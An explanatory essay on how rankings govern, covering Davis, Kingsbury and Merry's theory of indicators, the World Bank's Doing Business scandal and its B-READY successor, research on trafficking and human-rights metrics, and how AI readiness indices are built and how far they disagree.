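# Governance by indicators, applied to AI readiness indices and AI safety scorecards

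## What is an indicator, and how can it govern?

An indicator is a score, rank or grade that people use to compare and judge countries, companies or other bodies. Examples include Transparency International's Corruption Perceptions Index and the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) uses to compare living conditions across countries. Rankings of this kind have multiplied since the 1990s, and some now concern artificial intelligence (AI). Readiness indices rank countries by how well prepared they are to use, build or govern AI, and safety scorecards grade AI companies on their safety practices. Nobody is obliged to act on a ranking, but governments rewrite laws to improve their rank, and donors consult rankings when they decide who gets aid.

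Kevin Davis and Benedict Kingsbury, who taught law at New York University, and Sally Engle Merry, who taught anthropology there, tried to explain how indicators govern in *Indicators as a Technology of Global Governance* (2012). They asked who makes indicators, what kind of knowledge the making produces, and whether power moves from some people to others as a result. By a "technology" of governance they mean any mechanism for influencing behaviour or distributing resources, such as a law, a loan or an advertising campaign, and they claim that a ranking is one too.

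### From data to indicator

Davis and colleagues define an indicator as a named collection of rank-ordered data that purports to represent how different units (countries, institutions, companies) perform. Its producers simplify raw information about a complicated social matter. Other people can use the result to compare the units with one another or over time, and to judge them against a standard.

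Their example is a census. A table showing how many people are under 15, how many are between 15 and 64 and how many are 65 or older is not an indicator. It becomes one when somebody calculates

(people aged 0–14 + people aged 65 and over) ÷ (people aged 15–64),

calls the answer the "dependency ratio", and does the same for other countries. A country with 25 million children, 15 million older people and 60 million in between scores 40 ÷ 60, or about 0.67, and can now look worse than a neighbour at 0.5. The arithmetic is trivial. Most of the work is in the name, which turns a 67-year-old shopkeeper into a dependant and an unemployed 30-year-old into a supporter.

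Naming is the first of four features of indicators that Davis and colleagues identify. To call a number "transparency" or "human development" is to claim that such a thing exists and that the number measures it. Sometimes the measure comes to define the thing, as IQ tests did with intelligence. The producer, the body that designs or publishes the indicator, can also keep the same name for decades while changing the calculation.

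Indicators also rank what they measure, which puts pressure on those ranked low to "improve" in the indicator's own terms. The ranking can be as coarse as a division into red, yellow and green, and by the same test letter grades count too. A list that sorts countries into types is not a ranking unless it places some types above others.

Indicators also simplify, and the compiler has the most freedom to do this in a composite index, which combines several measures into one score. The compiler chooses the measures, fills gaps in the data, and gives each component a weight, or share of the total. These weights can determine which country ranks first. Suppose country A scores 80 for health and 50 for education, while country B scores 60 and 75. With equal weights, B leads by 67.5 to 65. If health makes up 60 per cent of the total, A leads by 68 to 66, though nothing in either country has changed.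 Many components are also proxies, measurable things used in place of something that nobody can measure directly, such as life expectancy for health.

Doubts about the data get lost as it is turned into an indicator. Davis and colleagues call this uncertainty absorption, a term they take from the organisation theorists James March and Herbert Simon. It happens when people pass on the conclusions they drew from evidence without the evidence itself. The person who filled in a questionnaire may know that one answer was a guess, but the minister who reads the final rank does not, so the figure looks most certain to those with the most power to act on it.

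The last feature of an indicator is that people use it to judge. Judging by a number requires some view of what is good, and indicators often rest on a larger view of what a good society is and how a country becomes one. Producers often leave this embedded theory unstated. A producer who awards more points when employers can dismiss workers more cheaply has taken a side in an old political argument.

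### Who gains power, and how

Davis and colleagues offer hypotheses about how indicators affect governance. They support these with two case studies, which they do not present as typical, and they do not measure the general effect of indicators. Their argument is best read as a list of places to look for such effects.

Davis and colleagues argue that people who produce indicators should be counted among those who govern, even when they hold no office and command no money. It can be hard to say who the producer is. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development publishes the PISA rankings of school systems under its own name, but at the time of their article an Australian consultancy prepared them under contract. Davis and colleagues compare such a publisher to a consumer-goods company that puts its brand on the output of a long supply chain. Readers of indicators also gain a little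 power. A Toronto resident who sees Costa Rica's low grade in the US State Department's Trafficking in Persons Report may take her holiday elsewhere.

Indicators also differ from treaties in how their standards are set. Diplomats negotiating a treaty bargain and vote in an openly political process, while the specialists who define a "good" score meet as experts and draw their authority from science. Because a ranking introduces a standard and applies it at the same time, each government on the list has its own grievance. Davis and colleagues expect this to produce demands for something like due process.

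An indicator's influence on decisions ranges from direct to very diffuse, though few organizations follow one mechanically. The World Bank allocates aid partly by its own governance indicators. The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US government aid agency, borrows indicators from the World Bank. Less directly, a government may change its laws because it expects investors to look at a ranking, or because its own officials have come to accept the ranking as a guide to proper conduct.

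Governments can contest an indicator by refusing to supply data, attacking the method or sponsoring a rival index. But an opponent has to find the theory embedded in the indicator before arguing with it, and that theory may be hidden in choices about weights and missing data that only a specialist can follow. This makes power harder for most people to contest, but easier for those with technical training, who can win arguments about a formula that they might have lost in a parliament.

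### Why decision makers like them

Davis and colleagues name five real attractions of indicators. The most obvious is efficiency. A ready-made score saves time, money and expertise, which matters to a human rights committee with a growing pile of country reports. But choosing among dozens of competing scores also takes expertise, and organisations without it may make worse decisions when poor indicators are well marketed. Another attraction is consistency. A numerical rule such as "Approve the grant if (A × B)/C > 3" gives the same answer whoever applies it. Davis and colleagues claim only that this is likely to strengthen a decision's authority in some contexts, and the rule will also repeat any error in A, B or C each time it is used.

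The transparency of indicators is more doubtful. Anyone can read a rank, but the raw data may be confidential, and users seldom study the method even when the producer publishes it. An indicator's scientific authority depends on which scientists endorse it and how respected they are, and association with a few prominent scholars can strengthen it considerably. A public number is impartial in that it keeps a decision maker's private hunches out of the decision, which is why it appeals most where the public trusts the decision maker least. But someone has already used their judgement in choosing how to simplify the data, and that person may be the decision maker or a supplier who knows what the decision maker would like.

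Journalists may pay less attention to these choices as an indicator becomes established. Davis and colleagues ran a small survey of how the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Economist* covered the Human Development Index, the Corruption Perceptions Index, Freedom House's Freedom in the World and the World Bank's Doing Business. They compared coverage in the first year after each indicator's creation with coverage in 2004 and 2009. Journalists discussed the indicator itself early on, but after a few years they mostly reported the score as a fact about the country, with virtually nothing about where the data came from. The survey is described in a footnote and a few sentences, with no systematic counts, so it only suggests a pattern in three elite publications. A broader media analysis by the UNDP office that produces the Human Development Index partly counters this pattern.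 It examined a month of coverage in six languages in 2009 and found that about 60 per cent of articles gave at least some definition of the index.

### Doing Business

Doing Business was the World Bank's annual ranking of countries by how easy their laws made it to run a firm. Its staff asked lawyers in each country (183 countries by the 2011 edition) what a hypothetical company would have to do to start up, hire and fire workers, enforce a contract and so on. A country generally scored better if these tasks took less time, cost less and required fewer procedures.

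Davis and colleagues find that this design rests on several contestable beliefs: that formal law matters and informal practice does not, that quick, cheap and simple rules are good, and that elite lawyers know how small firms cope with the law. The last belief is odd because the project was inspired by the Peruvian economist Hernando de Soto. He did not trust lawyers to know how hard it was to set up a firm, so his researchers simulated the process in Lima in the 1980s.

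One founder estimated that the project cost about $2 million a year, which is very little given its influence. World Bank staff used five of the project's ten indicators as "guideposts" when they scored one of the 16 criteria that mainly determined how the bank allocated aid. The Millennium Challenge Corporation drew on the project for two of its six measures of economic freedom, and a country had to beat the median on at least three of the six to qualify for money. Georgia's government made climbing the ranking a priority, was named top reformer in 2006 and bought newspaper advertisements to publicise its success. Even critics seemed to accept that the ranking had prompted reforms. The World Bank later said that its assessments had "helped spur" nearly 4,000 of them. This is the bank's own count and cannot show how many governments would have reformed anyway, a question that statistical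 studies of rankings have since examined.

The hardest fight before 2012 was over one component, the Employing Workers indicator. The International Trade Union Confederation, the International Labour Organization (ILO) and allies in the US Congress complained that it favoured deregulated labour markets and that international lenders were using it to press poor countries to dismantle worker protections. In 2008 the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group agreed that the indicator was inconsistent with the spirit of key ILO conventions. Congress passed a law telling the Treasury secretary to push for change. In April 2009 the bank stopped using the indicator in aid decisions and promised to revise it, and the 2011 report gave it no weight. Contesting an indicator can therefore work, though removing this one component required pressure from a global union federation, a UN agency and an act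 of Congress.

*Doing Business* ended after internal reports in June 2020 identified data irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions, according to the World Bank (2021). That August, the World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) announced a pause in publication and a review of the last five editions. The bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out who had changed which data. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reconstructed the China case almost day by day in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

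On 16 October 2017, the 2018 edition of the World Bank's *Doing Business* report was ready for the printer, with China in 85th place, down from 78th. Chinese officials had been complaining about their rank for months, and the bank was in delicate talks with its member countries, including China, about raising more capital. Aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked what would happen if the team added Hong Kong's data to China's. That would have put China 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, ruled it out on political grounds. Counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai did not work either, because the same rule would have helped China's rivals too. A few team leaders then looked for entries that were open to argument and changed three of them, on starting a business, legal rights and paying taxes. The changes raised China's score by nearly one point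 and its rank by seven places, back to 78th.

In that episode, a difference of less than a point was worth seven places, so the ranking made countries that barely differed look far apart. One of the three changes to the data concerned a Chinese law on secured lending, about which experts honestly disagreed. Readers of the published rank could not have known about that disagreement, but the people altering the data did, and it made their change easier to defend.

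Machen and colleagues did not accuse Chinese officials of anything improper, and found no proof that Kim ordered illegitimate changes. Georgieva, who had since moved to the International Monetary Fund, told Devex that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (*World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*). The investigators also found that, for the 2020 edition, staff had raised Saudi Arabia's data to lift the country above Jordan in a list of top improvers, and had withheld credit for reforms in Azerbaijan. They described a standing conflict of interest, because the bank sold advice to governments, some of it on improving the conditions that Doing Business measured. Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, wrote in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that events had confirmed his concern about how easily people could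 manipulate the rankings.

The World Bank discontinued its Doing Business ranking on 16 September 2021, eight days after its evaluators finished a draft report on how governments and the bank used it. The evaluators therefore turned their recommendations into lessons for a successor, as the Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* explains.

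### B-READY

The successor is Business Ready, or B-READY. The World Bank's *Business Ready* (2024) introduced it as an assessment that also considers the interests of workers, consumers and the natural environment. It covers ten topics under three headings: regulation, public services, and how efficiently the two work in practice. According to the World Bank's *B-READY Overview*, it surveys a representative sample of actual firms as well as lawyers and other experts, whom the bank now offers to pay. The bank has also promised to publish the raw data, scores and calculations, as Engineering News reported in *World Bank project to produce open-access investment climate reports for 180 countries*.

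The World Bank's B-READY had no overall winner when it first appeared in October 2024. Hungary, Estonia and Singapore each led one of its three categories. In *World Bank launches new business climate survey*, Lawder linked this design to the bank's wish to avoid its earlier troubles. The first edition covered 50 economies and the second, in December 2025, covered 101. The World Bank's *Economies covered by B-READY* sets a target of about 180 by 2027.

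These changes fix real problems in the data, but some critics think the embedded theory has changed less. *From Doing Business to B-READY* (2025), a commentary also published in Asia Times, acknowledges that the new method is public but argues that the ranking is more fragmented and still rests on investor-driven assumptions. Its main example is labour standards. The choice of informants gives this complaint some support, because lawyers describe the law and firms describe the practice, which leaves employees with no obvious place in the survey.

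Splitting the ranking into parts did not stop governments from chasing it. In September 2026, Pakistan's companies regulator approved reforms to improve the country's B-READY performance, according to The Express Tribune's *Reforms to improve B READY ranking* (2026). Pakistan already ranked 17th of 101 on one topic, business entry. An Indian government factsheet of June 2026, which IANS covered in *Economic reforms boost India's global standing* (2026), still cited the country's rise from 142nd to 63rd in the old Doing Business ranking, nearly five years after the bank abandoned it.

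### The Human Development Index

The second case study in the 2012 article, the Human Development Index, is milder. UNDP launched the index in 1990 to draw attention away from national income as the measure of a country's success. It averages three proxies with equal weight: life expectancy for health, a schooling or literacy measure for education, and income per head. Its architect, the economist Mahbub ul Haq, openly wanted a single number "of the same level of vulgarity as GNP" that could compete with gross national product for attention. His adviser Amartya Sen at first objected to combining so much in one figure, and later called the index a "deliberately constructed crude measure". Haq defended the equal weights by arguing that nobody had a prior reason to prefer others.

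Davis and colleagues found only modest examples of anyone using the index formally to make decisions. UNDP does not systematically tie its aid to the index, and among large multilateral bodies only the European Union appeared to take parts of it into account. Instead, the index influenced how experts, journalists and politicians talked about development. Developing countries still protested when UNDP added a ranking of countries by human freedom in 1991, objecting to a UN body adopting one society's idea of freedom. A later index of political freedom lasted only one year. The comparison with Doing Business suggests that an indicator's influence depends a good deal on money and institutional backing, though two cases are not enough to establish this.

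### Regulating the people who rank

If producers of indicators govern, it may be reasonable to govern them too, and Davis and colleagues sketch several ways to do it. Rules could require producers to disclose their methods and their methods' limits, let interested parties take part in the design, and answer for harm to outsiders. An external body could hold indicators to standards of reliability and validity. Public money could fund rival indicators so that people don't all quote the same ranking. The most pointed proposal is that organisations that already hold other kinds of power could refrain from publishing rankings at all.

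The Doing Business affair is a fair test of these ideas because it came to light years after they were published. Disclosure of methods alone would not have caught the China changes, because the published method was not at fault. Access to the underlying data or routine outside audits might have caught them, and Machen and colleagues recommended both. The bank has adopted openness in B-READY, but it has not adopted abstention and still lends to governments that it ranks.

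Other proposals concern users. Training could teach officials and the public about the drawbacks of indicators as well as their benefits. This may matter more than overseeing producers, because the Independent Evaluation Group found in 2008 that decision makers typically read Doing Business alongside other indicators, so fixing any one of them has a limited effect. The bodies that indicators govern could also be given access to scientific expertise to help them challenge the indicators. In 2011 more than 40 countries commented on the Human Development Index at the UN Statistical Commission, many of them critically, and they could argue in technical terms because national statistical offices spoke for them. A government without a strong statistical office is much less able to respond to its rank.

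## What do rankings hide, and do they change behaviour?

Merry followed the 2012 article with *The Seductions of Quantification* (2016), a book about how people make indicators. She attended meetings at the United Nations and at non-governmental organisations (NGOs) where people discussed how to measure violence against women, human trafficking and respect for human rights. An anthropologist's method suits this subject because most of the argument about what a number will mean happens before anyone publishes it.

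Counting first requires deciding what to count and which cases to treat as the same. Merry accepts that numbers are quick to compare and look impartial, but she calls the resulting knowledge "decontextualized, homogenized, and remote from local systems of meaning", as Henry notes in her 2017 review of *The Seductions of Quantification*.

These decisions are hard to reopen later, partly because of what Merry calls "expertise inertia" and "data inertia". Expertise inertia means that people with experience and standing in a field have the most say over a new measure, so earlier decisions about who counts as an expert carry over into it. Data inertia means that experts mostly build measures from existing figures, because collecting new data across the world is slow and expensive. Berman and Hirschman (2018), in *The Sociology of Quantification*, describe existing data in Merry's cases as both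 a major resource and a serious constraint. For example, if a country's only figures on violence come from the police, the country will look safer when women are too frightened to report an attack.

### Violence against women

UN organisations developed competing ways of measuring violence against women. One asked women about specific acts in the past 12 months, such as whether a husband had punched, slapped, choked or burned them. Another included questions about emotional abuse and fear, and a third concentrated on injuries. If a husband never hits his wife but seizes her wages and threatens to hurt the children, a survey that asks only about blows or injuries would not count her as a victim, though one that asks about fear would.

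Merry had worked with domestic violence support groups in the United States. The women in those groups minded the humiliation, the demands for money, and the threats to their children and pets more than the blows.

The designers adapted the list of acts for Bangladesh by adding acid throwing, smashed fingers and other forms of violence common there. This made the survey more accurate in Bangladesh but harder to compare with surveys elsewhere. According to a review of *The Seductions of Quantification* in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*, Merry shows that the choice between a standard list and a local one was often arbitrary.

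The people making these choices were mostly Western experts, and the women whose lives they measured usually had no say. The UN Statistical Commission, where national statisticians meet, led one attempt to measure violence against women worldwide. In Merry's account, an issue that had once mobilised political movements became a technical question for specialists. She also argues that the commission's indicators treat violence as something that happens between two people, which leaves out racial and economic inequality.

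### The Trafficking in Persons Report

The US State Department has published its Trafficking in Persons Report since 2001, under a law Congress passed in 2000. American embassies gather information from local governments, police and NGOs, and the department then places each country in a tier, from Tier 1 (best) to Tier 3 (worst). In 2004 the department added a watch list between Tiers 2 and 3. A country with a low rating can lose American aid, though waivers and existing sanctions mean that this rarely happens.

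The trafficking report covers victims, prosecutions and convictions, and one government decides what counts as adequate effort. Merry finds that it rests on the theory that countries stop trafficking by prosecuting traffickers. This theory overlooks places where families sell their own women and children. It also does little to explain why people end up in exploitative work. The reasons Merry gives include debt, violent marriages, bad housing and sometimes a wish to travel. A government that relieved rural debt might therefore protect many people but gain little in the rankings.

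The victim numbers are weak too. Harvey (2020), reviewing *The Seductions of Quantification*, explains that estimates vary hugely between organisations and from year to year because trafficking is illegal and victims are often afraid to speak. The Global Slavery Index, which the NGO Walk Free produces, has similar problems. In openDemocracy's *Politics of numbers*, critics ask why Walk Free kept publishing figures it knew to be highly suspect, and why others who also knew kept repeating them. Their account differs from the usual case of uncertainty absorption, in which readers never learn of the doubts.

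### UN human rights indicators

Merry's last case is a set of indicators that the Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights developed to help measure whether governments comply with human rights treaties. The office concentrated on what states do through law and policy. Merry objects that this leaves out corruption, environmental damage and the effects of global capitalism, which can harm people's rights even in a country with excellent laws.

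Hardly anyone adopted the indicators. Merry calls the project "a technology in search of an audience", and Berman and Hirschman add that nobody connected producing the numbers to a clear purpose for using them. *The Seductions of Quantification Rebuffed?* describes how the UN committee on economic, social and cultural rights similarly failed to engage with data on water and sanitation. So officials do not always find numbers seductive. The UN indicators lacked the powerful government and annual publicity campaign that supported the trafficking report.

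### What Merry wanted alongside the numbers

Merry wrote that quantification "has a great deal to contribute to global knowledge", and she credited indicators with drawing attention to abuses, validating victims' experiences and holding governments to account. She wanted people to read indicators alongside ethnography and other accounts grounded in local knowledge, and she wanted those most affected to help design the indicators.

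Merry's reviewers mostly agreed with her diagnosis but wanted her to say more about the remedy. Henry asked for examples of indicators that centred on structural inequality. The *Stanford Social Innovation Review*'s reviewer complained that Merry never showed how much difference wider participation would make. More awkwardly, the same reviewer noted that Merry credits the trafficking report with the most impact, though it is one of the cruder indicators in the book and falls well short of her standards.

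David Cingranelli, who reviewed Merry's book for *Human Rights Quarterly* in 2017, was a founder of the CIRI Human Rights Data Project, which scores governments on their respect for rights. A co-director of that project, replying to other critics in openDemocracy's *No single dataset is sufficient for understanding human rights*, argued that quantitative scholars had produced many important findings, but that the usefulness of those findings depends on knowing how the data were produced and choosing the right data for the question. Merry would probably agree. But a minister who sees a headline about the country's rank probably won't read the codebook, as a scholar can be expected to do.

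### Trafficking laws

If the crude trafficking report did prompt governments to act, that is a serious argument for ranking. *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) tests whether it did. Kelley and Simmons argue that a poor rating can mobilise campaigners at home, embarrass the officials responsible and worry outsiders such as investors. They measured whether a country had fully criminalised trafficking, which required a law covering sex and labour trafficking of men, women and children, with minimum sentences of three to five years.

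Fewer than 10 per cent of countries had criminalised human trafficking when the United States began monitoring them, and about 70 per cent had done so by the time of Kelley and Simmons's study. The increase alone is weak evidence that monitoring worked, because a UN protocol adopted in 2000 also required its parties to pass such laws. Kelley and Simmons therefore estimated how likely each country without such a law was to pass one in each year from 2000 to 2011, controlling for civil liberties, the share of women in parliament, ratification of the protocol and how many countries in the region had already criminalised trafficking.

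Countries in the report were 3.6 to 3.9 times as likely to pass a law in a given year as countries outside it. If 5 in 100 unlisted countries acted in some year, roughly 18 in 100 otherwise similar listed countries would. The effect also varied by rating:

| Rating | Share of all ratings | Likelihood of criminalising in a given year, relative to unlisted countries |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 18% | 2.6 to 3.4 times |
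| Tier 2 | about 50% | 1.7 to 1.9 times |
| Watch list | 21% | 4.6 to 4.9 times |
| Tier 3 | about 11% | 7.2 to 8.2 times |

The Tier 2 estimate is statistically weak. The large increase is at the watch list, where the State Department publicly says a government is not doing enough. Falling to that level or below for the first time roughly doubled a country's likelihood of acting, but only by the third year, which seems about as long as it takes to pass a law. American aid by itself had little effect.

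These results could be misleading if the State Department gave bad ratings to countries that were about to act anyway. It apparently did something like this with Jordan, to speed up a slow process. In general, though, countries with low ratings had more corruption, weaker rule of law and fewer civil liberties, all of which should have made them slower to act. The main results also held when Kelley and Simmons left out the European Union, and when they left out the report's first four years. They still caution that their statistics cannot definitively establish causation.

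Merry could accept every number in that table, because the outcome measured is the kind of law that the State Department asks for. Kelley and Simmons found good evidence that governments moved towards the theory embedded in the report, but this doesn't show whether the theory is correct. They themselves see no reason to think that criminalisation on the American model is the best or only response.

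### Business regulation

Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, examined the World Bank's Doing Business ranking before the data scandal ended it. By 2015, more than 50 governments had committees that used the ranking's data to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with these committees made an average of 2.7 reforms a year, against 1.2 elsewhere, and they climbed 11 places while the others fell 13. Each reform also raised their rank by more, about 1.03 places compared with 0.55. Doshi and colleagues think this is a sign that the committees helped governments choose reforms strategically. The evidence is suggestive, but they did not know when each committee began, and governments that were already climbing may have set some of them up.

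They also looked for a change after 2006, when the bank first published a full ranking. After allowing for the existing trend, they found a break in two of four measures of how hard it is to start a company. The cost fell immediately by about 5 per cent and the number of procedures by about 2 per cent. These effects are small, though the bank had introduced its ratings gradually, which would make any break less sharp.

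The most direct test was an experiment on 150 American investment professionals. Each read the same facts about an unnamed emerging economy's growth, inflation, unemployment and income per head. One group also learned that the country ranked 30th in Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third group was given no rank. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the rank of 30 were about 1.1 points more willing to recommend investing than those who saw 130. A rank of 30 gave no clear advantage over no rank, so the effect came from the bad rank. After adjusting for the investors' backgrounds, the gap between 130 and no rank shrank to about 0.6 points and became less certain. Doshi and colleagues stress that the experiment does not prove that a better rank brings in actual investment.

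Politicians certainly behaved as if the World Bank's Doing Business ranking mattered. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, promised to take the country from around 130th to 50th, and later to 30th. His government drew up 46 proposals that closely followed the components of the bank's index, had state leaders commit to a 98-point plan, and then ranked the states. When Bihar came 21st, Modi's finance minister used the result against the state's chief minister before an election.

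Doshi and colleagues call themselves agnostic about whether reforms of this kind were any good. They compare them to teaching to the test.

### Aid donors

The World Bank and the US government have money to lend or withhold, so it is hard to tell how much of their influence comes from ranking alone. Honig and Weaver (2019), in *A Race to the Top?*, studied the Aid Transparency Index, which is produced by an organisation with far less leverage. Publish What You Fund, a small British NGO, uses the index to rank aid donors by how much they disclose about their spending. Honig and Weaver compared donors' transparency before and after the index covered them, and used interviews to find out why donors reacted.

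A study co-written by Weaver concluded that the Aid Transparency Index had gained real power over donors by giving them clear benchmarks. In a summary on Publish What You Fund's *Does the Aid Transparency Index work?*, Weaver attributes the index's authority to the NGO's independence and its work with donors and outside reviewers to check each year's results. Publish What You Fund produces the index and hosts the summary on its website, but the study was published in an academic journal. The case matters to the general argument because the donors being ranked were the powerful party.

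### Reactivity and Goodhart's law

Sociologists call it reactivity when people change their behaviour because they are being evaluated. The best-known study of reactivity to rankings is Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder's *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), about American law schools and their annual ranking in *U.S. News & World Report*.

Espeland and Sauder describe how rankings can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Part of a school's score comes from a survey of its reputation, and respondents who know little about a school may fall back on its previous rank, so a trivial gap one year can turn into a real one. Rankings also change what people pay attention to, because a single scale makes a school with an unusual mission look like a worse version of the others. Some schools gamed the formula by moving applicants with low test scores into part-time programmes, whose scores the magazine did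 not count at the time. This raised the published average even though the school taught much the same people.

In their later book, *Engines of Anxiety*, Espeland and Sauder found deans who lived with a constant "fear of falling". Berman and Hirschman note that few people subject to the rankings thought the numbers had improved matters.

The part-time trick is an example of Goodhart's law. In work on monetary policy in the 1970s, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to break down when policymakers use them for control. In the popular version, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A proxy tracks what it stands for only while people have no special reason to change one without the other, and a ranking gives them that reason. Problems can also arise without cheating. *The Limits of Data*, published in *Issues in Science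 and Technology*, warns that even well-meaning policymakers can lose sight of whatever the data leave out when they have to justify every action with data.

Merry and the scholars who study rankings as social pressure can both be right about Doing Business, because it scored the rules on paper and governments changed the rules on paper. But Doshi and colleagues cite a comparison of the World Bank's legal data with its own surveys of firms, which found large differences between the two. Firms in some countries with poor ranks for construction permits got their permits faster than firms in countries with better ranks. India's government cut the official time to register a business from 27 days to one, which is a real gain for people registering one. Modi's opponent Rahul Gandhi asked whether doing business had become any easier for ordinary Indians, which a higher rank could not show.

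The gap is probably narrower for the Aid Transparency Index, because a donor that publishes more about its spending has become more transparent, even if nobody reads what it publishes. The gap may be very wide for trafficking. Kelley and Simmons cite some research suggesting that strict enforcement makes trafficking routes between countries less likely, so the new laws may well have helped. Checking this would require reliable counts of victims before and after each law, and the available estimates are too inconsistent for that.

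## What do AI readiness indices measure, and how do they steer governments?

AI readiness indices rank countries by combining proxies such as internet access, research papers and published strategies. One of the most widely cited is the Government AI Readiness Index, which the British consultancy Oxford Insights launched in 2017.

### How Oxford Insights builds its index

The 2024 edition combined 40 measures in three groups, or "pillars" (government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure), and covered 188 countries, as the Tashkent Times reported. Such measures come in different units, so a compiler first has to put them on a common scale. The usual formula is

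score = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value) × 100,

where the lowest and highest values are those of the worst and best countries. Suppose 60 per cent of a country's people are online, and the figures for all countries run from 20 to 100 per cent. The country scores 50. If the worst country then improves to 40 per cent, the first country's score drops to 33, although nothing there has changed.

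The compiler then averages the scores. Oxford Insights used equal weights in the three-pillar version, according to *Data Critique*, a University of California project page. Oxford Insights filled most gaps in the data with the average for countries in the same region and income group, so part of a country's score could come from other countries' figures.

For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the index with 69 measures in six pillars: policy capacity, governance, AI infrastructure, public sector adoption, development and diffusion, and resilience. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. In the new edition, they assessed how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public", because governments also buy, promote and regulate AI.

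A change of rank between 2024 and 2025 is therefore weak evidence that the country itself changed. China climbed from 23rd to 8th. Iida and colleagues attribute the rise to growing evidence of Chinese capability, including its research output and models such as DeepSeek, and think its true position is higher still. The redesign may also have helped. China has the world's second-highest scores for AI infrastructure and for development and diffusion, while its lowest score, 49 out of 100, is for public sector adoption, the pillar closest to the index's earlier focus.

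Adding countries to an index also changes other countries' ranks. *Data Critique* lists seven countries, including Monaco and North Korea, that Oxford Insights once left out for lack of data. All seven are in the 2025 ranking, above every country ranked 175th or lower.

The weights in the 2025 edition are harder to establish. *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023) included an annex on its method, but the 2025 report does not, though anyone can download the data. A plain average of the six pillars gives India 69.5 and Switzerland 65.4, yet Switzerland ranks 26th and India 27th. India's big advantage is in policy capacity, where it scores 96 to Switzerland's 39, so that pillar probably counts for less than a sixth of the total.

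Oxford Insights also had to withdraw the 2025 results it published that December, because they contained incorrect scores and ranks. It released corrected results in January 2026. The Philippines' governance score rose from 70.84, the figure reported by the news site Context.ph (2026), to 83.34. Saudi Arabia's state news agency had already used the original results to announce that the kingdom led the Middle East and North Africa, as Arab News' *Saudi Arabia emerges as regional leader in govt AI services* (2025) reported. The kingdom still led the region in the corrected results.

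### Why India has such different ranks

India is near the top of Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy ranking and about 71st in the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) AI Preparedness Index. Its rank in other indices falls in between.

| Index | Countries covered | What it mainly counts | India's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Global AI Vibrancy | 36 | Research and notable AI models | Near the top |
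| Government AI Readiness Index 2025 | 195 | Policy, infrastructure, and use of AI by government and industry | 27th |
| Global Index on Responsible AI 2026 | 135 | Laws, programmes and conditions that protect people's rights | 46th |
| IMF AI Preparedness | 174 | Digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation | About 71st |

Part of the gap arises because one ranking covers only 36 countries, so no country can place 71st in it. Population probably matters more. Suppose a country of 1.4 billion people has one AI engineer for every 5,000 inhabitants, and a country of 10 million has one for every 500. The large country has 280,000 engineers and the small one 20,000, so the large country ranks far ahead on total engineers but far behind on engineers per person. A large population also raises the totals for research papers and notable models, whereas measures of skills and internet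 access usually describe the average resident.

Oxford Insights combines the two kinds of measure with a third, the government's plans. India's 96 for policy capacity reflects a clear national policy, resources committed to it and international cooperation. Its score for development and diffusion, which covers the AI industry and the supply of skilled people, is only 55. An investor looking for engineers and a minister worried about displaced workers could reasonably use different rankings.

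### How far the indices agree

Levy Yeyati (2025), in *Are we ready for AI?*, checked whether India was unusual. He began with five indices: those of Oxford Insights, Stanford and the IMF, Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, and the Going Digital index of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which is not specifically about AI. He put all the scores on a scale from 0 to 100, calculated the correlation between each pair of indices, and averaged the correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

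The average correlation between the indices was 0.47. Adding the AGILE Index, which scores AI governance, and the first edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI lowered it to 0.33. At a correlation of 0.47, one index accounts for about 22 per cent of the variation in another, and at 0.33 for about 11 per cent. India's best and worst ranks were 61 places apart, compared with 31 for China and 4 for the United States.

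Correlations between pairs of indices varied widely. The correlation was 0.93 between Oxford Insights and the IMF, 0.88 between Tortoise and Stanford, and only 0.05 between Tortoise and the OECD. It was −0.44 between the Global Index on Responsible AI and Stanford, so countries that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. Indices that focus on government and institutions seem to agree with one another, as do those that focus on industry and research.

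The low average correlation also depends on which countries the indices cover. Correlations tend to shrink when a ranking covers only similar countries, and Stanford's 36 countries are a much narrower group than the IMF's 174. Levy Yeyati accepts that differences in coverage, timing and data sources explain part of the disagreement. His better evidence comes from components that supposedly measure much the same thing. Across six of the indices, scores for innovation and research correlated at only 0.58 on average.

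He blames five structural problems:

- Producers define AI readiness differently.
- They measure what is easy to measure, and so miss informal innovation and work that nobody has documented in English.
- Their data lag behind the technology.
- They apply one yardstick to Norway and Nigeria.
- Their political assumptions influence policy, because governments "invest for the index" instead of for their citizens' needs.

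*Are We Ready for AI?* (2026), the version that the Inter-American Development Bank published, softens the last criticism. It replaces political distortion with "misalignment with systemic transformation" and claims only that the problems "might incentivize" countries to chase a score.

Levy Yeyati's main example of what the rankings leave out is Latin America. Uruguay has strong digital public services but scores modestly on indices that give a lot of weight to patents and research papers. Even after he adjusted for income per head, countries in Latin America and the Caribbean scored about nine points lower than others on the Oxford Insights index. He believes this is partly because the index overlooks their achievements and partly because they really are behind. The region also has its own ranking, the Latin American AI Index (ILIA). The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing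 AI indexes* (2025) lists it among the few that cover both the development of AI and its governance.

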